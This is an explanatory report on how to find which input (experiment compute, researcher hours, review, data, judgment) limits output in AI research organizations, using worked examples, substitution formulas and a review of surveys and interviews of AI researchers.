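# How to Find Out Which Resource Limits a Research Organization

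## What does it mean for a resource to bind?

A research organization produces findings from several inputs: people's time, equipment, information, and the judgment to use them well. At most times, given what the organization already has, increasing one of these inputs would raise its output more than increasing any other. That input is the binding constraint. Getting more of the others may add little or nothing, even if they are costly, hard to get, or the subject of constant complaint.

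To decide what to buy and whom to hire, managers need to know which input binds. Forecasters of AI research also want to know, because how much faster the field would move if AI systems took over the researchers' work depends on whether researchers or computer chips limit progress.

### The inputs of AI research

An AI research organization draws on at least seven inputs.

- Experiment compute is the time that accelerators (chips such as GPUs, built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models) spend testing research ideas. Final training runs and service to users compete for the same chips but do not count as experiment compute.
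- Inference compute is accelerator time spent running models that already exist. In research much of it powers AI agents, programs that write code, start experiments and read the results. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organization had by mid-August 2026 reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor.
- Researcher hours are the time people spend designing, coding, running and analyzing.
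- Research judgment, which researchers often call taste, is skill in choosing which questions and experiments are worth running and in interpreting what comes out. Hiring adds hours at once and judgment more slowly.
- Review is the time that colleagues spend checking code, plans and results before the work moves on.
- Data includes text to train on, and also the tasks and grading schemes that researchers use to train and test models.
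- Elapsed time is the calendar. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, extra chips and extra people may shorten the sequence only a little.

Researchers use these inputs in a series of steps. They devise an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch the bugs, and merge the ideas that worked into a core training run. According to OpenAI, a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) lists five inputs whose shortage could stall AI progress: labor, experiment compute, inference compute, data, and training compute. Whether a shortage of one input does stall progress depends on how far the inputs are complements, meaning how little use each is without the others.

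### An example with three resources

Suppose that every experiment takes 1,000 GPU-hours, 20 hours of a researcher's time and 5 hours of a reviewer's time, and that none of these can substitute for another. Ten researchers working 160 hours a month each supply 1,600 hours. The table shows the monthly supply of the other two resources.

| Resource | Needed per experiment | Monthly supply | Experiments the supply allows | Left over at 80 experiments |
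|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Researcher-hours | 20 | 1,600 | 80 | 0 |
| Reviewer-hours | 5 | 450 | 90 | 50 |

The organization completes 80 experiments, the smallest of the three capacities, so researchers are the binding resource. With ten times as many GPUs, it would still complete 80 experiments, but 920,000 GPU-hours would be idle instead of 20,000.

The marginal value of a resource is the extra output from one more unit of it. Here, one more researcher-hour adds a twentieth of an experiment, and one more GPU-hour or reviewer-hour adds nothing. Every experiment still needs GPUs, but the organization could lose up to 20,000 GPU-hours a month without running fewer experiments. If it lost 30,000, it would drop to 70 experiments, and GPUs would bind.

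Marginal values of different resources have different units (experiments per GPU-hour, experiments per reviewer-hour), so economists often prefer elasticities. The elasticity of output with respect to an input is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. In the example, the elasticity is 1 for researcher-hours and 0 for the other two inputs.

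If the organization then adds 12.5 percent more researcher-hours, for a total of 1,800, output rises to 90 experiments. Researchers and reviewers are now both fully busy, so adding more of only one would not raise output. A manager who tested one input at a time would find that nothing helped. But each additional 20 researcher-hours and 5 reviewer-hours together would allow one more experiment, until the GPUs run out at 100.

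The example also shows the difference between scarce, expensive and binding resources, which people tend to confuse. A resource is scarce if its supply is limited, so that using it for one thing leaves less for another. All three resources here are scarce. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $3 and an hour of anyone's time costs $150. The monthly bill is then $300,000 for GPUs, $240,000 for researchers and $67,500 for reviewers. GPUs are the biggest expense, but they do not bind. At 80 experiments, spending another $3,000 on researcher-hours allows one more experiment, while spending it on GPUs allows none.

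### Where the idea comes from

The mathematical version dates from 1939, when the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published a booklet on planning production. He showed that the best plan for a factory comes with a number for each resource, which measures how far the optimum would move if slightly more of that resource were available. He called these numbers "resolving multipliers". Western economists call them shadow prices, or marginal values. Researchers in the West rediscovered the mathematics without knowing of the Soviet work, as Koopmans (1975) recounts in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, his lecture for the Nobel prize in economics that he shared with Kantorovich. The American mathematician George Dantzig developed the general method, linear programming, from scheduling problems in the US Air Force.

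One of Koopmans's conditions for an optimal plan is that a good used below its available supply has a price of zero. In the example, compute has a price of zero because 20,000 GPU-hours are idle. A shadow price is a derivative, so it holds only near the present plan. Each of the next 200 researcher-hours in the example adds a twentieth of an experiment, but further hours add nothing because review capacity is used up.

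Factory managers know the idea better from Eli Goldratt, who popularized it in his 1984 business novel *The Goal* and named it the theory of constraints. *Theory of constraints* (Blackstone, 2001) quotes his definition of a constraint as "anything that limits the performance of a system relative to its ...". This is narrower than the usage in linear programming, where a constraint is any limit in the problem, even one the plan never reaches. It is broader in another way, because it includes limits that aren't resources, such as a policy or a lack of customers.

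Blackstone illustrates the theory with a production line of six stations, which can handle 15, 12, 18, 10, 14 and 15 items an hour. At first customers buy only 8 an hour, so the market is the constraint and a faster machine would waste money. When the firm adds a salesperson, demand rises to 12 and the fourth station, at 10 an hour, becomes the constraint. The first station must then be idle a third of the time. Keeping it busy would pile up unfinished items in front of the slower stations without increasing the factory's output. The spare capacity is also useful after a breakdown, when the other stations have to work faster than the fourth to refill the stock of parts in front of it.

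Goldratt's procedure has five steps. Managers identify the constraint, get as much out of it as they can, match everything else to its pace, and only then pay to enlarge it. The fifth step is to start over, because the constraint will have moved. If the firm raised the fourth station's capacity to 12 an hour, the second station would have the same capacity and no slack left.

Goldratt's approach is a good guide where work passes through fixed stations in a fixed order. Research is less rigid because one resource can often substitute for another. An idle machine tool cannot do a salesperson's job, but a research team can often use spare chips in place of researchers' thinking.

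### When one input can stand in for another

In the three-resource example, researchers could also have a second way of working. Instead of designing an experiment carefully, they could run a cruder, larger one that takes 2,000 GPU-hours, 10 researcher-hours, and the same 5 hours of review. If both kinds are equally informative, the best plan is a mixture that averages about 73 careful experiments and 13 crude ones a month, or 86.7 in all. GPUs and researchers are then both fully busy, and both have a positive marginal value. Running one more experiment a month takes either 3,000 extra GPU-hours or 30 extra researcher-hours.

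Extra GPUs added no output before, and only the available methods have changed. More than one resource can now bind, so the useful question is which one gives the most extra output per dollar. At the prices above, an extra experiment costs $9,000 in GPU time or $4,500 in researcher time, so researchers are the better buy. GPUs would be the better buy if the price of a GPU-hour fell below $1.50.

With many methods to choose from, economists replace the list of recipes with a smooth formula. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the standard one to AI research. If K is research compute and L is labor, research effort F is

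F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. At σ = 0, compute and labor are perfect complements, which organizations must combine in fixed proportions, as in the first version of the example. Between 0 and 1 they are complements on balance, and above 1 they are substitutes. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), the Cobb-Douglas case.

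Suppose compute (K) and labor (L) have equal weights (γ = 0.5) and both start at 1, and labor then grows tenfold while compute stays fixed.

| σ | ρ | Research effort with ten times the labor | Research effort with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1 (no gain) | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 times | 1,024 times |
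| 1 | 0 | 3.2 times | no ceiling |

In the row for σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1/0.55, or about 1.8. As labor grows without limit, the second term in the denominator vanishes and F approaches 1/0.5 = 2. Any σ below 1 gives a similar ceiling. For the rows with σ between 0 and 1, the ceilings match those in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on how fast AI software could improve with a fixed stock of chips.

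In the two right-hand columns, as σ goes from 0.83 to 1, the gain from ten times the labor rises only from 2.8 to 3.2, while the ceiling rises from 32 to infinity. So someone could know quite accurately what a tenfold increase in staff would do and still not know what a thousandfold increase would do. Forethought similarly objects that the usual estimates in the economic literature come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, and that forecasters then extrapolate them over several orders of magnitude. Attempts to estimate σ from AI companies' records have so far produced opposite results.

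The formula also leaves out the step from effort to progress. In Whitfill and Wu's model, F measures only effort, and a second equation converts effort into better algorithms, with a penalty for duplicated work among people working in parallel. Ten times the researchers and ten times the compute would give ten times the effort but, if that penalty applies, less than ten times the progress. The results also depend on how labor and compute are weighted. At σ = 1, with compute weighted at 0.8 instead of 0.5, ten times the labor yields about 1.6 times the effort, half of what the table shows.

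Those weights differ from one field to another. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) estimates separate elasticities for computing and for authors' skill, using 151 deep-learning models from papers published between 2012 and 2021 on two computer-vision tasks. It concludes that a competitive firm doing research with deep learning would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research generally. The data end before AI agents began doing research, so the balance may well be different now. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to apply intuitions from a chemistry department to an AI company.

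To compare inputs per dollar, a manager can divide each input's elasticity by its share of spending. The input with the highest ratio is the one to buy next. Cunningham and colleagues show that if an organization already minimizes cost, and doubling every input doubles effort, each input's elasticity equals its share of spending. All the ratios are then 1, another dollar adds the same amount of effort whichever input it buys, and only the budget binds. Organizations do not always reach this point, because chips arrive late, good reviewers take years to train, and managers cannot buy research judgment by the hour.

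### Whose output, and over what period

Suppose that, in the original example with fixed proportions, AI tools halve the researcher time each experiment takes, from 20 hours to 10. Each researcher can now do twice as much and would report this. The ten researchers have time for 160 experiments, but reviewers still have only 450 hours, so the organization completes 90, which is 12.5 percent more than before. Uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise output, is therefore 2 for a researcher and 1.125 for the organization. Cunningham and colleagues expect uplift to be smaller for the organization than for the researcher in real AI companies too, since labor is only part of what research uses. OpenAI likewise cautions that its overall pace of progress will probably lag behind its counts of code and experiments.

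A team can also be short of something that the organization has in plenty. Suppose one team has 400 of the 1,600 researcher-hours but a quota of only 10,000 GPU-hours. It has enough researcher time for 20 experiments but enough compute for only 10, so its members would be right to say that compute holds them back. The other teams, with 1,200 researcher-hours and ample GPUs, complete 60. The organization gets 70 experiments instead of 80 while 30,000 GPU-hours sit idle. It needs a different quota, not more chips. The constraint is a policy, much as Goldratt allowed.

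In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities and required researchers to run it only in more secure environments. The following week, within the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analyzed, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up about 85 percent of the loss. Secure environments had become the limit for people working on Astra, but OpenAI interprets the shift of chips to other work as a sign that compute stays valuable when one use of it is restricted. The figures cover only allocation, so they cannot show whether the replacement experiments were worth as much as the ones they displaced.

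The period matters for two reasons. First, almost everything is fixed within a week, but an organization can hire or rent within a quarter and build a data center within a couple of years, so a resource that binds this month may be in surplus next year. Second, substitution gets easier with time. Forethought notes that long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher than short-run ones, and borrows an explanation from the economist Charles Jones. A sudden influx of workers at first crowds around the existing equipment, but people later invent methods that suit the new mix. Forethought suggests that very fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks, but this is a conjecture, and it would not speed up an experiment that takes a month to run.

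Automation also changes which resource binds. OpenAI expects that as agents take over more of the work, the tasks hardest to automate will fill a growing share of researchers' time and become the bottlenecks. It also expects that compute may matter more as other limits ease.

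## What do AI researchers say holds them back?

Several groups have interviewed or surveyed AI researchers since 2021 about what limits their work, and the answers conflict. In the largest survey to compare resources, researchers put people well ahead of compute. In later interviews with researchers from leading companies and universities, compute came up about twice as often as data. AI safety organizations mostly report a shortage of senior staff. Few of these studies asked which resource would raise output most if increased, so the answers don't directly identify the binding constraint.

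### Eight interviews about automation

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports on one-hour interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. Owen worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, and the British government's AI Safety Institute paid for the study. Three of the eight worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Four of the eight had experience with large language models at leading companies or on leading open-source models.

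The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that Owen brought a fixed list of topics but could follow up on the answers. He first asked participants to walk through a typical day. From their descriptions he identified six kinds of work:

- creating hypotheses, from the choice of a research direction down to the plan for a single experiment
- designing experiments, which includes writing the code, making it efficient and debugging it
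- running experiments
- analyzing results
- communicating with colleagues
- studying other people's work

Researchers move back and forth between these. A bug or an odd result can start a small cycle of hypotheses and tests inside the larger one.

Owen asked which tasks AI might automate within five years and what it would mean if AI agents could pass certain tests, but did not ask which resource was holding the participants back. Three of the eight did mention compute, but as an obstacle to automation. AI agents need chips to run on, and these participants thought a lab might prefer to use its spare chips for experiments and for training larger models. They were predicting that running agents would compete with experiments for compute, not reporting that a shortage of chips was slowing anyone's work in 2024.

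Six participants said that planning and choosing hypotheses mattered a great deal, though their descriptions suggest they spent little dedicated time on it. One explained that a project on an unimportant topic goes wrong from the start. All eight participants described engineering and debugging as important and slow. One estimated that debugging took about 70 percent of coding time, counting everything after the first failure. Another had spent at least a month writing variants of a single model component, and thought an agent that could implement well-defined experiments would automate 60 percent of the job.

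A task can take most of the day without limiting output, so the time spent on engineering doesn't show that it was the constraint. In the earlier example, halving the researcher time per experiment raised output by only 12.5 percent because reviewers became the limit, which would also have limited the gain from faster engineering.

A task that takes little time can also limit output. Suppose that in the same organization, planning takes 2 of the 20 researcher-hours per experiment, less than any other task, and one experiment in five produces something useful. The organization then gets 16 useful results a month from 80 experiments. If another 2 hours of planning per experiment raised the success rate to three in ten, the researchers would complete only 73 experiments a month but get about 22 useful results, over a third more.

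The share of time a task takes limits how much saving that time can achieve. Someone who no longer had to do 60 percent of their work could do at most 2.5 times as much. One of Owen's participants warned that automation's effect might be much larger or smaller than the share of hours suggests, and Owen leaves open how faster tasks would translate into faster projects.

These interviews are also dated because the participants were mostly thinking of assistants that suggest code. Most expected better assistants over the next five years, with few tasks fully automated, but two years later OpenAI counted three days of agent work for every day of human work. Owen's list of the kinds of work is probably still accurate, but his account of how researchers divide their hours may not be.

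### A survey that compared talent, data and compute

The best-known attempt to rank the inputs is a 2022 survey of American AI researchers by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. At the time, a proposed national AI research resource would have cost $2.25 billion, and the case for it rested largely on the theory that researchers lacked compute. CSET published a report on the survey and later a conference paper, *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024).

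The team collected email addresses for 27,172 authors who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021 while at a US institution. It added 3,894 people in AI jobs in industry, found through LinkedIn data. The survey was completed by 410 people and partly answered by another 123, together less than 2 percent of the list. Of those who finished, 67 percent worked in academia and 29 percent in industry. The median respondent took eight minutes.

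The ranking of the three inputs depends on the question:

| Question | Talent | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the success of your most significant project | 90% | 51% | 52% |
| First spending priority if your project's budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Strongly agree that more of it drove AI progress over the past decade | 32% | 47% | 59% |
| Strongly agree that more of it will drive AI progress over the next decade | 35% | 44% | 40% |

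In the last two rows, "talent" means more researchers in the field. The same people put talent first for their own projects and compute first for the field's past progress. These answers are compatible because the rows measure different things.

The first row measures how much a project needed an input, which is weak evidence of how much more of it would help. In the earlier example, every experiment needs 1,000 GPU-hours, so a researcher would be right to call compute extremely important, even though another GPU would add nothing.

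The second row comes closest to measuring the binding constraint, because respondents said where the next dollar should go. Its flaw is that Gelles and colleagues combined two answers, "hiring researchers" and "hiring more programmers or engineers", into one category, which gave talent two chances of being picked. If the two answers split that category's share evenly, each would still be ahead of compute, but not by much.

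The last two rows concern the whole field, where a few very large models may account for much of the progress. Respondents expected better algorithms to gain the most importance. The share who strongly agreed that algorithms were important rose from 31 percent for the past decade to 53 percent for the next. They answered in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and the growth of compute did not slow afterwards. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), the training compute of notable AI models has been doubling about every five months. This growth doesn't show which input mattered most, but it makes the 2022 forecasts a poor guide to opinion today.

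The survey also asked how often, over the past two years, a lack of compute, data or available researchers had made respondents reject, revise or abandon a project. They rejected and abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or researchers than because they lacked compute. A lack of data was also a more common reason than a lack of compute for revising projects, but a lack of researchers was not. Seventy-six percent had revised a project at least sometimes because they lacked compute.

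Academics and people in industry gave similar answers. Academics had spent less money on their most compute-intensive project but reported about as many GPU-hours. Much of the difference in spending may come from how respondents counted costs, since 82 percent of academics used machines on their own premises, compared with 52 percent of people in industry, and may have entered the cost as zero. Similar GPU-hours may also not mean similar amounts of compute, because newer GPUs do more work per hour and the survey did not capture that. More academics than industry researchers said their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it, but academics were not significantly more worried about the future.

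Heavy users of compute were the exception. Respondents who had used more GPU-hours worried more that a lack of compute would keep them from contributing to AI research, and they had changed plans more often for that reason. According to CSET, they also chose compute more often as their top budget priority. Academics with very high use were the most worried group.

The finding that most American AI researchers were short of talent or data is most relevant to policies meant to help those researchers in general. Heavy users of compute matter more for forecasting how fast the most capable systems will improve. Gelles and colleagues say that compute constrains progress on large general-purpose models, and that this affects a small minority of researchers.

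### What researchers near the frontier said in 2025

In August and September 2025 Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers, most of them closer to that minority. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) analyze the transcripts in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies, four had recently left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. Field had invited 182 people. He found some through papers on self-improving AI, some through conference workshops, and the other ten through professional contacts and referrals. People who already had views on automated AI research were therefore probably overrepresented.

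Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might speed up AI research, whether companies would release systems able to do so, and what governments should do about the risks. Interviewers also asked what might constrain this progress. Interviewees mentioned some constraint in 16 transcripts, with compute appearing in 11 and data in 5. Some of those who mentioned compute regarded it as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

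Participants were looking ahead to a time when AI systems supply most of the labor. Compute could limit progress then even if it doesn't now, because labor would be plentiful. One researcher at a frontier company said human time "currently is a very key constraint on progress", and expected this to change once models could judge their own answers well enough.

Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought that models can produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. Both views suggest that research judgment might run short after automation, but neither Gelles and colleagues nor Owen measured it separately from talent or planning.

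Other parts of the transcripts have better evidence about compute. In ten transcripts, researchers gave limited compute as a reason companies might keep their best models for doing AI research to themselves. Chips that serve customers cannot also run research. One former frontier-company researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1,000,000 of researcher salary. This is a guess about a future system, but it shows that people who know these companies expect chips to have a valuable internal use besides serving customers.

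The counts are somewhat uncertain. Field and colleagues did not ask everyone the same question about resources, so the 14 people who did not mention compute may have disagreed or may have been talking about something else. Field alone sorted the answers about constraints, and the team did not check whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way.

The interviews also predate much of the recent change. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), an essay published a year later, notes that AI systems had already passed some of the milestones that participants named. Anthropic was reporting that its engineers wrote eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools, though they probably weren't eight times as productive. If so, something other than writing code was holding them back, and the line count isn't enough to identify it. According to *Verifying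 Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), how far compute limits frontier research was "not publicly established" as of June 2026.

### Organizations short of supervisors

In AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from advanced AI, interviews with people who hire offer a different view. In late 2025 MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. A major bottleneck for technical organizations was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organizations with money to hire still turned away promising juniors and looked for people who needed little guidance.

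This is stronger evidence than a complaint about scarcity, because funding and junior applicants were available and partly unused, as one would expect if supervision were the binding constraint. But the report synthesizes one interviewer's impressions and gives no counts, so it is hard to tell how many organizations were in this position. Some larger organizations had the capacity to grow, but internal rules on headcount stopped them. They could have removed those rules without finding new supervisors.

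These needs may have changed quickly. An earlier MATS report by yams, Jones and colleagues drew on 31 interviews from the winter and spring of 2024. Safety teams at the large AI companies then had a backlog of experiments and above all wanted experienced experimenters to work through it. Organizations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of money, and those with 10 to 30 wanted people who could manage projects and staff. By late 2025 organizations still wanted experimenters, but they expected AI to take over much of that work, and they described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. MATS interviewed different people in the two rounds, which may explain part of the shift.

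AI tools also seemed to make the shortage worse. According to MATS Research, experienced engineers notice and fix poor design in AI-written code, while juniors often accept the code and leave others to rewrite it. A junior with an AI agent could therefore need more attention from senior engineers than before.

Two other surveys of employers had partly similar results. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, more than ten hiring managers said they mainly struggled to find people who could lead work independently. The careers organization 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people at leading organizations, who had the most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew the field (Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*). A vacancy that is hard to fill is a sign of scarcity,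 but an organization could lack a Mandarin speaker for years without its research slowing down. Both surveys also asked about hiring, so it is unsurprising that the answers were about people.

### Why the answers differ

The studies disagree partly because they asked different people. Two thirds of the people who completed the CSET survey were academics, and few people build the most capable models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports estimates ranging from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer, and considers tens of thousands reasonable. A representative survey of AI researchers would therefore include few people from the companies that forecasters care about. Answers differed even within Owen's eight interviews. Participants who ran small experiments hardly mentioned running them as a task,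 but two others described running experiments as a serious burden, and one kept a large spreadsheet of which jobs would run when.

A survey about only one resource can show that the resource sometimes gets in the way, but not that it is the main limit. In July 2021, Lee, Puerto and colleagues surveyed 312 researchers who work on language processing for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023). They asked whether, in the past year, a lack of computational resources had prevented respondents from running experiments important to one of their projects, and 57.4 percent said yes. The CSET survey got nearly the same result on a similar question: 43 percent said they had never rejected a project for lack of compute, so about 57 percent had done so at least on rare occasions. But CSET also asked about data and researchers, and lack of these stopped projects more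 often.

The third reason, which is harder to correct for, is that researchers choose projects that fit the compute they have. One CSET respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that such projects could fill several lifetimes. Someone who works this way will truthfully report that compute did not delay the last project, but a lack of compute may have ruled out a larger project earlier.

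Later data fit this pattern. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs, and that range stayed steady over the three years while the largest training runs grew very fast. GPU counts clustered at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which the team attributes to the sizes in which institutions buy GPUs. This suggests that the available hardware often determines the size of an experiment.

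Universities had little hardware. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academics about the GPUs they could use and their cloud computing budgets. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no cloud budget.

Published papers also often understate how much compute projects use. Hao and colleagues could compare the number of GPUs reported in 140 papers with the number the authors said they used. In 46 percent of cases, the author had used more than the paper reported, often for experiments that were left out. So published papers cannot show how much compute a project used, let alone how much it would have used without a limit.

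If the respondent with several lifetimes of projects is right, and the small projects are about as valuable as the large ones, researchers lose very little by adapting to limited resources. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* notes that academics have often turned limited resources into ideas that others later scaled up. Lee and colleagues found that researchers at small companies were among those with the fewest GPUs, yet seemed to have the least trouble running their experiments.

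But some questions can't be answered with small experiments. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, several of the most consequential algorithmic innovations differ in benefit between small and large scale, so researchers who work on them need large experiments to learn whether they help. If these researchers choose a smaller project, they have to study a different question. None of the surveys asked how valuable people's unstarted projects were, so the results can't be used to distinguish these researchers from those who could study the same question with a smaller project.

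Gelles and colleagues also point out that some people choose fields or methods that need a lot of compute, which may itself explain why heavy users worry more about it. These researchers would be the first to ask for extra chips, and probably the best prepared to use them. An organization that gives GPUs to whoever asks for them could therefore keep sending more compute to the teams that already have the most, whether or not those teams produce the most with it.

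### Asking about a project that ran late

An interviewer can ask researchers to imagine a different supply of chips or staff, as Forethought's interviewers did. Another approach is to ask about something that has already happened. "What is your bottleneck?" invites an opinion, and "describe a typical day" mostly reveals how people spend their hours. People fill their waiting time with other work, so a ten-day wait may never show up in a typical day. The last project that finished late is a better subject, because it has dates:

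1. When did you expect to finish, and when did you finish?
2. When did each step start and end, and what was each one waiting for?
3. What did you do during each wait?
4. If that wait had been shorter, what would the next step have waited for?
5. How did the first version of the plan differ from what you did, and why?
6. Which other projects did you consider and drop, and why?

The fourth question is the most informative. Suppose a researcher blames a late project on GPUs because the main run spent ten days in a queue. The dataset for the run was not ready until the fourth of those days, so an empty queue would have started the run only six days sooner. The results then waited five days for the one qualified reviewer to return from leave. Without the queue, they would have waited eleven days for the reviewer, and the project would have ended on the same date. If the reviewer had been there,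 the project would have finished five days earlier with the queue and eleven days earlier without it.

The last two questions are meant to identify researchers who have already adapted their plans to limited resources. They use the CSET survey's distinction between rejecting, revising and abandoning a project, but ask for a particular case instead of how often this happens. A researcher who says that compute is no problem may also mention that the original plan called for a model ten times larger. The interviewer can then ask whether the researcher would have learned more from the larger version, and would have given up the smaller one to run it.

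One late project is weak evidence of a shortage, since a reviewer may simply have been on leave. If the same wait turns up in ten projects from different teams, it is more likely to reflect a shortage. Interviewers should also speak with the reviewers and the people who allocate the chips, because researchers may not know what caused a wait. A team may be right that it lacks GPUs while other GPUs in the building sit idle, as in the earlier example of the badly set quota. People often misremember dates, so it helps to have the calendar and job records open during the interview.

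## What do questions about ten times more compute or staff reveal?

The dates of a late project show where the time went, but not what the team would have done with more resources. To find that out, an interviewer can ask a counterfactual question, meaning one about what would happen if an input were larger or smaller. For example, the interviewer could ask, "Suppose your team has ten times as many GPUs from tomorrow and nothing else changes. What would you do with them?"

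The answers are guesses, but they address what matters for finding the limit, which is whether more of an input would raise output. They can also reveal shortages that don't appear in any record, for example when researchers plan around the GPUs they have and never submit larger experiments.

Almost everyone will say yes to "Would more compute help?", since they don't pay for the extra GPUs and can easily think of some use for them. "What would you do with it?" is more useful because a colleague can check the answer. One researcher might name three shelved experiments, the rough size of each, and the decisions that depend on the results. That researcher could use more GPUs this week. Another might say only that more compute is always useful. That person would have to come up with experiments first, so ideas or planning time probably limit their work more than compute does.

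Whether someone can list experiments they would run with ten times more compute doesn't settle whether compute is the limit. Someone who has worked with four GPUs for years may have no list because they stopped thinking about experiments that need forty, and might have one after a week's thought. Some lists consist of experiments that the team shelved because they weren't very good. It helps to ask which experiment the respondent would run first, and at what point the list would run out.

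The team in the earlier example has 400 researcher-hours a month, enough for 20 experiments, but its quota of 10,000 GPU-hours covers only 10. With ten times the quota, it would run 20 experiments, use 20,000 GPU-hours and leave 80,000 idle. If the interviewer asks only whether more compute would help, the team will say yes, and a manager might grant the whole 100,000. If the interviewer asks which extra experiments the team would run, the team will list only ten, and the manager can see that doubling the quota is enough.

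### Turning an answer into an elasticity

Interviewers ask about increases of different sizes, so their results are hard to compare directly. One way to put them on a common scale is to assume that the elasticity is the same at every level of the input. Multiplying the input by some number then multiplies the speed by that number raised to the power of the elasticity, and so

elasticity = ln(speedup) / ln(multiplier).

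For the team above, ten times more compute gives twice the speed, and the elasticity is ln 2 / ln 10 = 0.30.

This elasticity of 0.30 is an average over the whole range from one to ten times the compute, so it is a poor guide to the effect of the next 10 percent. If the elasticity were constant, 10 percent more compute would raise output by about 2.9 percent. But this team would complete 11 experiments instead of 10, a gain of 10 percent, because all of its gain comes from the first doubling of compute.

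Another team could have the opposite pattern. Suppose it is studying a training method that only works in models five times larger than any it can now train. Ten percent more compute would not be enough to train one, but ten times more might double the team's pace. Both teams would truthfully answer "twice as fast", and both answers convert to 0.30, even though 10 percent more compute would help the first team a lot and this one not at all.

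So it is a good idea to ask about 10 percent more as well. The tenfold question is still useful because it gets people to think beyond their current plans, and because forecasters want to know what very large changes would do.

### Five interviews about 900 times more labor

In March 2024, five current or former researchers at leading AI companies answered a counterfactual question about labor, and Forethought published the results in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In the scenario, 30 AI copies replace each employee of the participant's company. The copies have the employee's skills and can do anything the employee could do with a computer and the internet, but they think 30 times faster, so the company has 900 times as much labor. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, and the company has enough additional chips to run the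 copies.

Each participant first chose a past project that had lasted at least a month, ideally one that improved AI capabilities, and estimated how long it would have taken in the scenario. For every bottleneck they named, the interviewer asked whether abundant labor could get around it. Participants then estimated how long the company would need to make the progress that would normally take 3, 10 and 30 years. Finally, the interviewer went through a list of ways to get more out of the same compute, such as experiments without bugs, better design, smaller experiments, and better allocation of GPUs and people.

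Most participants named the time experiments take to run as the main limit. One said that compute was already the bottleneck, because there was a backlog of tasks to run. Since this describes 2024 rather than the scenario, it is the most direct evidence in the interviews that compute was limiting research somewhere at the time. The evidence is weaker if the backlog was mostly marginal experiments, which would not be worth many GPUs. Compute also may not have been the bottleneck for all research at these companies. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, uses little compute, and one participant thought that talent limited it more than compute did.

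Forethought summarizes the estimates as progress between 2 and 20 times faster, and stresses that participants were very unsure. The individual answers vary more than that range suggests. The last column uses the formula above with a multiplier of 900.

| Researcher | Speedup of one past project | Speedup of overall progress | Implied elasticity of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' progress in 2; 10 years' in 4 or 5; 30 years' in 10 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
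| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' in 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years' in 3 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' in 0.3; 10 years' in 3 or 4 | 0.13 to 0.34 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 years' in 1; 10 years' in 1 or 2 | 0.16 to 0.34 |

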